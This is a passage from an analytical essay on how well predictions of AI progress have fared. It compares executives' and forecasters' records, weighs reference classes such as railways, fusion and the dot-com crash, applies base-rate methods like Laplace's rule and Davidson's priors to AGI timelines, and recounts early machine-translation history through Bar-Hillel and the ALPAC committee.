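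These 239 promises are also far from a fair sample of claims about AI. Musk made 78 of them, and 95 were about self-driving. Leaving Musk out wouldn't improve the record, though. He kept 5 of his 78 promises on time, or 6 per cent, and everyone else kept 8 of 161, or 5 per cent. (Both figures include promises without a stated outcome, so the comparison is rough.) A more serious problem is that people mostly remember and collect bold promises. If a company promises a slightly better model in the spring and delivers it, that promise is unlikely to end up in a database about bubbles.

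The annual State of AI Report has a very different record. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, its graders counted 33 (48 per cent) as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Its forecasters also chose their own questions and graded their own answers, but they looked only a year ahead. The gap between 48 per cent and 10 per cent may mostly reflect how difficult the claims were.

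### Forecasts of test scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict how AI systems would score on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed scoring method. The best system then scored about 7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57 per cent and the actual score was about 68 per cent. However, they overestimated progress on one benchmark, a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

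In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including some that could be checked early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities these participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

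| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models produced all four events, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If the events had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. Across all 38 questions that the institute could score, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, the superforecasters did about as well as the experts. The typical member of either group did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

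Forecasters in another tournament showed no overall bias because their errors in different areas cancelled out. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 questions from a forecasting website. Each forecast gave a range of possible values with probabilities attached. If forecasters have no bias, the true values should fall evenly across those ranges, with about half above the middle, and over the whole set they did. By question type, however, forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

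Prieto doubted that all these questions measured AI progress. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers used mostly for scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given half-year may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts also did only slightly better than chance. So the tournament supports the claim that people underestimated progress on benchmarks, but not that they underestimated AI progress in general.

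Later forecasters were more accurate. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

| Question | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
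|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
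| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent. As *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out, that score was already higher than the median forecast that earlier respondents had made for a year later. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher figures.

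Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. This is one of very few dated forecasts about danger that anyone has been able to score, although OpenAI was judging its own product.

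Experts were still underestimating AI's performance on benchmarks in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14 per cent for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard competitive-programming problems. GPT-5.2 had already reached 33 per cent.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some forecasters with nothing to sell have underestimated AI progress. In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate coding and then build superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo had gained some credibility from a similar forecast in 2021. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he got nearly everything right, though AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy three years before he expected and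 the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not happen.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts. For each measurable prediction, it calculated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. It put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to stop those from dominating. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 per cent.

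The group's scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Whether it grew as fast as predicted depends on which forecast one uses. Progress was only 66 per cent as fast as in the graph that the group originally published, which contained an error, but it was right on schedule compared with a typical run of the group's actual model.

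At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. So the error they found in the first year of their own forecast would delay its later events by a year or two, if everything else in it were right. But nobody could grade the most important claim, that automated coding leads quickly to superintelligence, because it wasn't due to happen in 2025.

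In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. By September, AI was writing nowhere near 90 per cent of code across the software industry. He may have meant companies like his own, but outsiders would have to rely on those companies' counts to check that.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much work it saves. The AI Futures Project cites a randomised trial by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, in which open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in their own work. The tools had improved by then, but the survey relied on the staff's own estimates, whereas the developers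 in the trial were timed by someone else.

### Why the two records differ

One common explanation is that doing well in a test is easier than doing a job. Suppose a self-driving car handles 99.9 per cent of junctions without help, which would be a near-perfect score on a benchmark. If a journey has 100 junctions, the car will complete it without help about 90 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power of 100). Over 20 journeys a day, it will need help on about two. An engineer who sees the 99.9 per cent figure may honestly believe that the product is nearly ready.

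Prieto's results fit this explanation, since his forecasters were too cautious about benchmarks and too hopeful about several other things. AI companies' revenue doesn't fit it, because revenue is very different from a test score, yet even people who expected very rapid progress underestimated it by almost half. Part of the reason is that the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year. One way to reconcile this with the cars is that people will pay for a chatbot that is often wrong because they can check its answer or ask again, whereas a car at a junction has to be right the first time. If so, AI products should arrive closest to schedule where somebody can easily catch the mistakes.

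Another explanation is that executives have something to sell and forecasters don't. This probably accounts for some of Musk's dates, but disinterested people can apparently be as hopeful as executives about technology that somebody has to build and install. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 in 2024, and the subject experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. The participants also overestimated, by a factor of at least 30, how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. Waymo had as much to gain from overpromising as Tesla did, but it added the cities it had promised.

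Knowing how well companies predict their own benchmark scores would help separate the effect of money from the effect of tests, but companies seldom publish such predictions in advance.

How forecasts fare also depends on which benchmarks are chosen. When the best score is 2 per cent, as it was on FrontierMath, a forecaster can be badly wrong only by guessing too high or by missing a sudden rise. When the best score is already 72 per cent, as on SWE-bench Verified, there is little room for results to exceed the forecast, and faulty problems in the test may put the last few points out of reach. Researchers design new benchmarks to be hard for existing systems, so scores are usually low when forecasts are made. This partly explains why AI has beaten so many benchmarks sooner than expected.

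None of these explanations justifies doubting every claim about AI by the same amount. The record of self-driving cars is a reasonable starting point for judging a claim that AI will be doing most office work unsupervised by 2029, because that would require a product to work reliably in thousands of different workplaces. It is a much worse guide to whether a laboratory will have a system that passes a demanding set of tests by then. Predictions of AGI can mean either of these, so two predictions with the same date can deserve very different amounts of doubt. In the spring of 2026, a panel of AI experts put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel used a strict definition of AGI, a system better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation.

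Accuracy in predicting AI test scores has not so far correlated with any particular view of AGI or its dangers. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected machines to outdo all human workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the early questions and beliefs about the risk of extinction. The superforecasters' record on these questions supports neither Véliz, who thought their low estimate was probably nearer the truth, nor people who prefer the higher one. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is safely "aligned" with its makers' wishes until something goes seriously wrong.

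## Which past technologies AI should be compared with

A forecaster who starts from the record of robotaxis will doubt AI much more than one who starts from test scores, and there are many other records to choose from. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing in *The Logic of Chance*. John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten consumptives. Both figures can be true, and Smith belongs to both groups, so he can't tell from them whether to go. Figures for English consumptives would be better, but he is also fifty and perhaps a smoker, and each detail he adds leaves fewer people to count.

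Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major account of probability meets some version of it, not just those that define probability as a frequency. He concluded that a probability is always relative to some condition. For example, Smith has one probability of doing well given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but he has no probability of doing well independent of any condition.

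AI is a computing technology, an investment boom and a research programme that began seventy years ago. Each description gives a different, rather short list of past cases to compare it with.

Forecasters often call such comparisons taking the "outside view". The phrase originally meant ignoring the details of a project and looking at how a reference class of similar projects had turned out. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complained that people now also use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Counting past cases has a good record as a forecasting method, but that record is no reason to trust a feeling that something sounds weird.

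Someone told Kokotajlo that people have to use the outside view to understand AGI takeoff because no one has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, since a base rate requires past cases. One reviewer of his essay found the distinction between inside and outside views useful and thought that banning the phrase "outside view" went too far. Kokotajlo also separates reference classes from analogies, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, most comparisons between AI and other things are analogies.

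### Railways and the internet

Many people who expect the AI boom to ruin investors still expect the technology to last. Their favourite precedent is the British railway mania of the 1840s. Railway share prices roughly doubled within a few years, according to *Railway Mania: The Largest Speculative Bubble You've Never Heard Of*, and in 1845 the government authorised about 3,000 miles of track, roughly as much as in the previous 15 years. Annual investment reached £44 million in 1847. Property Chronicle reports that at the height of the mania, private investors put twice as much money into infrastructure as the country spent on its armed forces.

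Share prices then fell by more than half, in what the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calls one of the greatest financial crashes in history. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), he argues that investors could have consulted trustworthy figures showing that demand would be too low. Yet the money they lost had paid for a national network that he describes as very useful. Sceptics who relied on the demand figures were right about the shares, but would have been wrong to conclude that railways wouldn't change Britain.

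The investors of the 1840s could look back on a British railway mania of the 1830s that was about half as large. Prices collapsed then but later recovered, and as *Railway Mania* (2010) notes, people made money. Odlyzko traces the delusions of the 1840s to that experience. The comparison led people to ruin even though it was with the same technology in the same country ten years earlier, and a closer one would be hard to find.

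The dot-com crash is the other standard precedent. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't return to its old peak until 2015. Telecoms companies had laid far more optical fibre than anyone then needed, partly because executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. Odlyzko, who measured it at the time, found that growth was closer to twofold a year. In *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Minevich (2026) says that the internet outlasted many of the companies that financed it.

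The economist Carlota Perez developed a theory from such cases in 2002. She argued that every technological revolution since the 1770s began with an installation period, in which speculators overpaid for new infrastructure. In her account, a crash followed, and then a deployment period in which the rest of the economy learned to use that infrastructure. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Railway Mania* calls the railways the "second confirming instance" of this pattern, after canals.

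But Perez started with technologies that did transform the economy and looked for crashes in their past. Her cases can show that revolutions often involve a crash. An investor or forecaster in the middle of a boom needs to know how often a boom and crash lead to a revolution, which requires also counting the booms that led to nothing.

### Fusion and supersonic flight

Sceptics prefer to compare AI with technologies that people have promised for decades and still don't have, such as fusion power. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Seventy years later, nobody sells electricity from a fusion power station. The best-known success came in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a fuel target hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light,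 but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

Fusion resembles AGI in some ways. Physicists knew that fusion was possible because it powers the sun, much as people who expect AGI point out that brains already produce general intelligence. Both fields made encouraging early progress and then missed their predicted dates. But a fusion reactor that only partly works has no customers, whereas AI systems that fall well short of AGI already earn billions of dollars, some of which pays for more research.

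The predicted dates for fusion also depended on money. In 1976 American officials drew up a plan with several possible dates for a demonstration reactor, each tied to a level of spending. They thought fusion might never arrive at the lowest level, and actual spending later fell below even that. When a field's budget changes this much, years are a poor measure of effort. Fusion has been delayed partly because it was hard and partly because governments didn't pay for the programme the planners had described.

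Supersonic passenger travel failed commercially, even though engineers delivered the technology they had promised. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. Airlines had reserved more than a hundred of a larger American supersonic airliner before Congress stopped funding it in 1971.

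Concorde is a good comparison for someone who doubts that AI products will be profitable. A system could do most intellectual work and still cost too much for most offices. The comparison doesn't support doubts that anyone can build AGI, since Concorde did fly. It also isn't very reassuring about danger, because a government might pay for a powerful system that no ordinary business could afford.

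The most obvious reference class is past predictions of AGI, none of which have come true. But that would be the case on any day before AGI arrived, however near it was, and perhaps only three to five of the failures are arguably independent of each other.

### What the lists leave out

People choose these examples already knowing how each technology turned out. They think of railways because trains still run, and of fusion because people still want it. Neither side is likely to list a technology that attracted excitement for three years and then vanished.

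The hype cycle, a curve that the research company Gartner introduced in 1995, is the best-known attempt to describe all such stories at once. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) explain in *Semantic Web And Software Agents* that it combines two other curves. One is for people's expectations, which rise and fall quickly, and the other is for the technology, which improves slowly and then levels off. Expectations climb to a peak, drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rise gently to a plateau as people find practical uses.

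An optimist can use this curve to treat any crash as a stage on the way to success. Gartner says that some innovations "fall off along the way", but the curve has no branch for them. In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed 20 years of Gartner's annual charts. *Worth Reading* (2020) summarises his lessons, which include that many technologies simply die, that others make progress when nobody is looking, and that nobody noticed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, from Icon Ventures, the firm where he worked, says that Gartner's predictions held up "Not that well". In 2016 the researchers Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert also looked for the cycle in Gartner's own data, and they found inconsistencies between the reports.

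So a fall from the peak isn't a reason to expect a recovery. Mullany also observes that important technologies often arrive with little fuss. That should trouble sceptics, because if it's true, a lack of excitement isn't a sign of soundness either.

It is also unclear whether AI should count as one case. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe it as a changing collection of techniques, each with its own cycle. Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, have been through more than one such cycle. In 1996 a researcher warned that any information business that didn't invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later he co-wrote an article conceding that expectations had been too high. By December 2024 Microsoft's chief executive was saying that agents would take over the logic of business software.

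Pitkäranta and Hyvönen are right that this earlier disappointment doesn't prove anything about the future, but it is some evidence that agents are harder to build than they look. More usefully, they collected sixteen earlier charts of AI's summers and winters and found that none showed a boom in software agents or in the Semantic Web, a plan from 2001 to make websites readable by machines so that agents could use them. Research on the Semantic Web flourished for about ten years and then faded, so anyone who counts AI's busts from the standard charts will miss one.

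Finance has better data. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), Greenwood, Shleifer and You avoided hindsight by choosing their cases before looking at the outcomes. They identified all 40 episodes between 1926 and 2014 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40, the shares then crashed, falling by 40 per cent or more within the following two years.

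Crashes were more likely the further an industry had outpaced the market. The chance was 20 per cent after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53 per cent after 100 and 80 per cent after 150. But because some industries kept rising, investors who bought after a doubling did about as well on average as the market. Health shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by over 65 per cent a year for three more years. Few people remember that boom, and Greenwood and colleagues point out that historical accounts usually start from bubbles that burst.

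They also tested an argument often made about AI, that a boom is sound if the companies' sales are growing. In the American data, sales growth didn't help identify which booms would crash, though it had some predictive power abroad. Heavy issuance of new shares, rising volatility and a sudden acceleration in prices were better warning signs.

The 40 episodes aren't independent, since four come from the dot-com boom and several others from 1929. They are also based on share prices, which don't show whether a technology turned out to matter. The industries whose shares crashed after 1929 included automobiles, chemicals and electrical equipment, which all later transformed daily life. To get a comparable base rate for technologies, someone would have to list all the technologies people were excited about in, say, 1995 and find out how many mattered twenty years later. Mullany's review comes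 closest, but it relies on a list of technologies chosen by Gartner.

### The fall in AI shares in 2026

AI shares began to fall after a record high on 6 October 2026. Over the next month and a half, seven large technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to an AFP report in The Standard (2026), and by 20 November the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year. Minevich wrote on 18 November that Nvidia was down more than 30 per cent. A few days later Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying a Wall Street Journal analysis, reported that Nvidia had fallen 48 per cent from the year's peak. Semiconductor shares had doubled and then fallen by 43 per cent, a large enough fall to count as a crash under Greenwood and colleagues' definition.

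James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal thinks a "mini-bubble" around data centres and their suppliers has burst, but says it is too early to tell whether a larger bubble around all of AI is deflating too. The first months of a decline may not settle the question. By the end of 2000 the S&P 500 had fallen nearly 15 per cent from its peak, and most of the dotcom crash was still to come. In late November 2026 the index was down 11.6 per cent.

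Such a fall in share prices is evidence about what AI systems can do only if it happened because the product works worse than investors had hoped. A share price is an estimate of a company's future profits, reduced for delay and risk, so it can also fall because competitors will force the company's prices down, because borrowing has become expensive, or because investors had paid too much for the shares.

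Analysts mostly gave AFP other kinds of reasons. Democrats did well in the midterm elections, and voters in many places considered measures to restrict data centres. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Investors had also begun to question whether the spending would ever pay for itself. That doubt is partly about capability, since customers pay less for tools that work badly, but nobody in the report said the models had stopped improving.

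A technology can work and still earn much less than it costs. Fakti.bg cites Axios estimates that technology companies could invest up to $7 trillion in infrastructure by 2030 but receive at most $3.6 trillion in revenue from it. The railways of the 1840s also worked, but their shareholders lost money because there were too few passengers for so many lines.

The crash is more useful for judging how AI is financed. CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI, and in October the yield on its bonds rose above 16 per cent, a level that usually means lenders fear a default. Morgan Stanley expected companies to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. Much of the money moves in circles, with chipmakers investing in AI companies that then buy their chips. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease payments on a data centre campus in Ohio for OpenAI, one of its customers. If one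 of these companies fails to pay, several others may be in trouble, and the European Central Bank has warned that these links make AI debt harder to assess.

Less money would probably mean slower progress, because training larger models is expensive. Minevich expects many distressed and underused data centres between 2028 and 2031, although he thinks the technology will keep advancing. The crash is therefore a reason to expect AGI somewhat later than predicted if the prediction assumed ever-larger spending, but it is hardly evidence about whether AGI is possible. The delay could also be small, since Anthropic raised $91 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, in the middle of the sell-off.

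Anyone who now counts falling prices as evidence against AGI should also have counted the rising prices of the boom before October as evidence for it, though both are equally weak evidence.

### Counting failed years

One can also estimate the chance of AGI without a comparable technology, using only the fact that people have been trying to build it since 1956 without success. Laplace's rule, which earlier gave a chance for the next forecast after a run of failed ones, can also be applied by counting each year of research as a trial. The rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any research begins, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

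After *n* failed years, the rule gives the next year a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of failing too. To find the chance that ten years in a row will fail, one multiplies ten such fractions:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + 10)/(*n* + 11)

Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 11). The chance of success within the ten years is one minus this, or 10/(*n* + 11). In 1976, after 20 failed years, it was 10/31, or about 32 per cent. In 2026, after 70, it is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. Fifty more years of failure have cut the estimate by more than half, and each further year lowers it by less. It would take 989 failed years in total to bring it down to 1 per cent.

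These figures are too high, though, because Laplace's rule starts from an absurdly high chance of success. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) points out that the rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the chance within ten years would have been 99 per cent. Nobody should be that confident about an ambitious research project, and the estimate shouldn't depend on the length of a trial.

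Davidson instead chooses a more sensible chance of success for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. The table applies this formula to the ten years after 1976 and the ten years after 2026.

| Chance of AGI in the first year of research | Next ten years, after 20 failures | Next ten years, after 70 failures |
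|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 32% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Someone who thought AGI would be easy has had to change their mind a great deal after seventy years without it, but someone who thought from the start that it would probably take centuries has learned almost nothing, because they expected this. Davidson concludes that the failure so far isn't strong evidence against AGI by 2036. A very low estimate of its probability has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was always going to be extremely hard, and a sceptic who holds that belief should defend it directly instead of citing the failures.

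Davidson had to return to reference classes to choose the first-year chance. He thought the most relevant class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years, and adjusted for having listed only successes. This gave a cautious estimate of about 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society suggested a chance below 1/130, but he had only two examples. Mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 notable conjectures each year, and this class had the best data but resembled AGI least. He settled on 1/300, but called all these arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

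A value of 1/300 gives about a 4 per cent chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Davidson defined AGI strictly, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money.

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong guide to the model, objected that there was no clear first trial and so no sensible probability for one. The model does imply, oddly, that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson also tried versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so success starts out very unlikely and becomes more likely for some decades. When he kept the chance of success within a century the same, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent, so the oddity doesn't much affect the result.

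### Counting research and computation

A calendar year seems a poor unit for a field that has grown as fast as AI, so Davidson also tried counting each 1 per cent increase in AI researchers' total years of work as one trial. He set the chance per trial so that a typical field, whose total grows by 4.3 per cent a year, would get the same answer as before. On the data he preferred, AI's total had been growing by about 11 per cent a year, which gives AI roughly two and a half times as many trials per year as a typical field.

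By this measure the 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 would count as about 40. The same formula then gives a chance of 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8 per cent, twice what he got from calendar years. Faster growth increases the number of both past failures and future attempts, but the increase in future attempts has more effect when the first-year chance is low.

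His last method counts each 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. He estimated that five doublings of computation contributed about as much as one doubling of researchers' total work. The increase from a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to the training of GPT-3 in 2020 is then equivalent to about 190 ordinary years. If the largest training run in 2036 cost $100 million, the increase from 2020 would add about 37 more years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 7 per cent. If it cost $100 billion, the increase would add about 70 years, and the chance would be 13 per cent. The $100 million assumption was soon out of date, since Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train.

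Davidson's central estimate from computation was higher still, at 15 per cent. He reached it by giving half the weight to calculations that start counting late, on the assumption that nobody could have built AGI before computers were powerful enough to run it. If so, the failures of the 1960s were mostly due to weak computers and shouldn't count against later attempts. Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would lower the chance to about 0.2 per cent, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. The early start mattered far less once Davidson weighted the years by technological progress or economic growth.

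Whether to measure AI's history in time or in computation depends on what one thinks has held AI back. Someone who agrees with Mitchell that researchers still lack an understanding of intelligence has little reason to count computation, since researchers had decades to think about the problem and more computing power was no substitute for that thinking. But anyone who thinks the early methods mainly needed larger machines should count computation and give less weight to the early decades.

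Davidson averaged several versions, allowing an initial 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems had come to AGI, so the figure is only a starting point. If the abilities of present systems were ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, a person who started from the calendar-year estimate of 4 per cent would rise to 29 per cent, and one who started from the computation estimate of 15 per cent would rise to 64 per cent. They would still be 35 points apart because one had counted the past in calendar years and the other in computation.

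## Machine translation and speech recognition after their funding was cut

In the 1960s and early 1970s, scepticism led American agencies to stop funding most research on machine translation, and led Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, to stop its work on speech recognition. Hundreds of millions of people now use both technologies. John Pierce, the Bell Labs director who told John McCarthy in 1961 that he was "not at all converted", had a large part in both decisions. His arguments were good, and much of what he said remained true for decades.

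### A demonstration with 250 words

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English almost at once. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had organised the demonstration with IBM, forecast that machines might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages in "five, perhaps three, years". *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes the event as probably the most influential publicity machine translation had ever received.

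The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, which listed word stems and endings separately. One rule chose between two English words based on a neighbouring item. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can belong to the word for "angle" or the word for "coal". The program printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule reversed a pair of words, so that *gyeneral mayor* became "major general". No entry had more than two English equivalents. The sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

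Hutchins doesn't think the demonstration was faked, since the program did produce the translations by its rules. Most of the sixty or so sentences were about chemistry, and with a bigger dictionary the program could have handled others built on the same patterns. But journalists were more impressed by the twenty or so sentences on other subjects, and the team had written dictionary entries specifically for those sentences. When Georgetown finally received a large grant in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 method for a few months and dropped it.

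A writer at the time called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk" flight, after the Wrights' first success. Samuel Langley's unpiloted model airplane is a closer comparison, because Dostert's team also left out most of what makes the full task hard, including words with many meanings and sentences the team had not prepared for.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who named the first-step fallacy after watching colleagues in this field, described the hardest of the unsolved problems in a few pages of *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

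"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. When English speakers read "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toy box, they choose the enclosure without noticing, because they know roughly how big these things are and that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Neither a dictionary nor the sentence's grammar contains that fact. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a machine could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their knowledge of the world to the page, whereas a machine could have the whole book in memory and still not know how big a toy box is.

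Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody could simply give the machine the knowledge. He thought this would require a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia wouldn't be enough, because people also draw inferences. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, although nobody has memorised all those facts.

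Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success had misled people. Suppose the possible meanings of the words in a twenty-word Russian sentence combine to give tens of thousands of English versions. A program settles the meaning of sixteen words and leaves four with three possible meanings each, so only 81 versions remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The program seems to have done nearly all the work, but the four remaining words are the ones its methods couldn't settle. He expected the last fifth of the problem to take many times the effort of the first four-fifths.

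He drew the moderate practical conclusion that researchers should stop waiting for full automation and build systems in which a person corrected the machine's output. He described high-quality translation of this partly mechanised kind as "Attainable in the Near Future" in a section heading of *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey to which he attached this argument.

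In 1960, Bar-Hillel alternated between two claims about machine translation. The weaker was that fully automatic high-quality translation would not come "in the foreseeable future", and the stronger was that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" meant. By 1962 he had settled on the stronger view, writing that it now seemed quite certain to him and a growing minority that the quality of machine translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators" (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

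Bar-Hillel's argument supports "not for many years" much better than "never". In 1960 nobody had a workable plan for giving a computer general knowledge, and a funder could reasonably conclude that nobody would have one for many years. To conclude "never", Bar-Hillel had to assume that people would need to write the knowledge down fact by fact. He didn't consider that a machine might learn much of it from large amounts of ordinary text.

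### What the ALPAC committee found

In October 1963 the American agencies funding translation research asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee. The committee, known as ALPAC, first met in April 1964 with Pierce as chairman. Two of its members had once worked on machine translation and, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), had become disillusioned with it.

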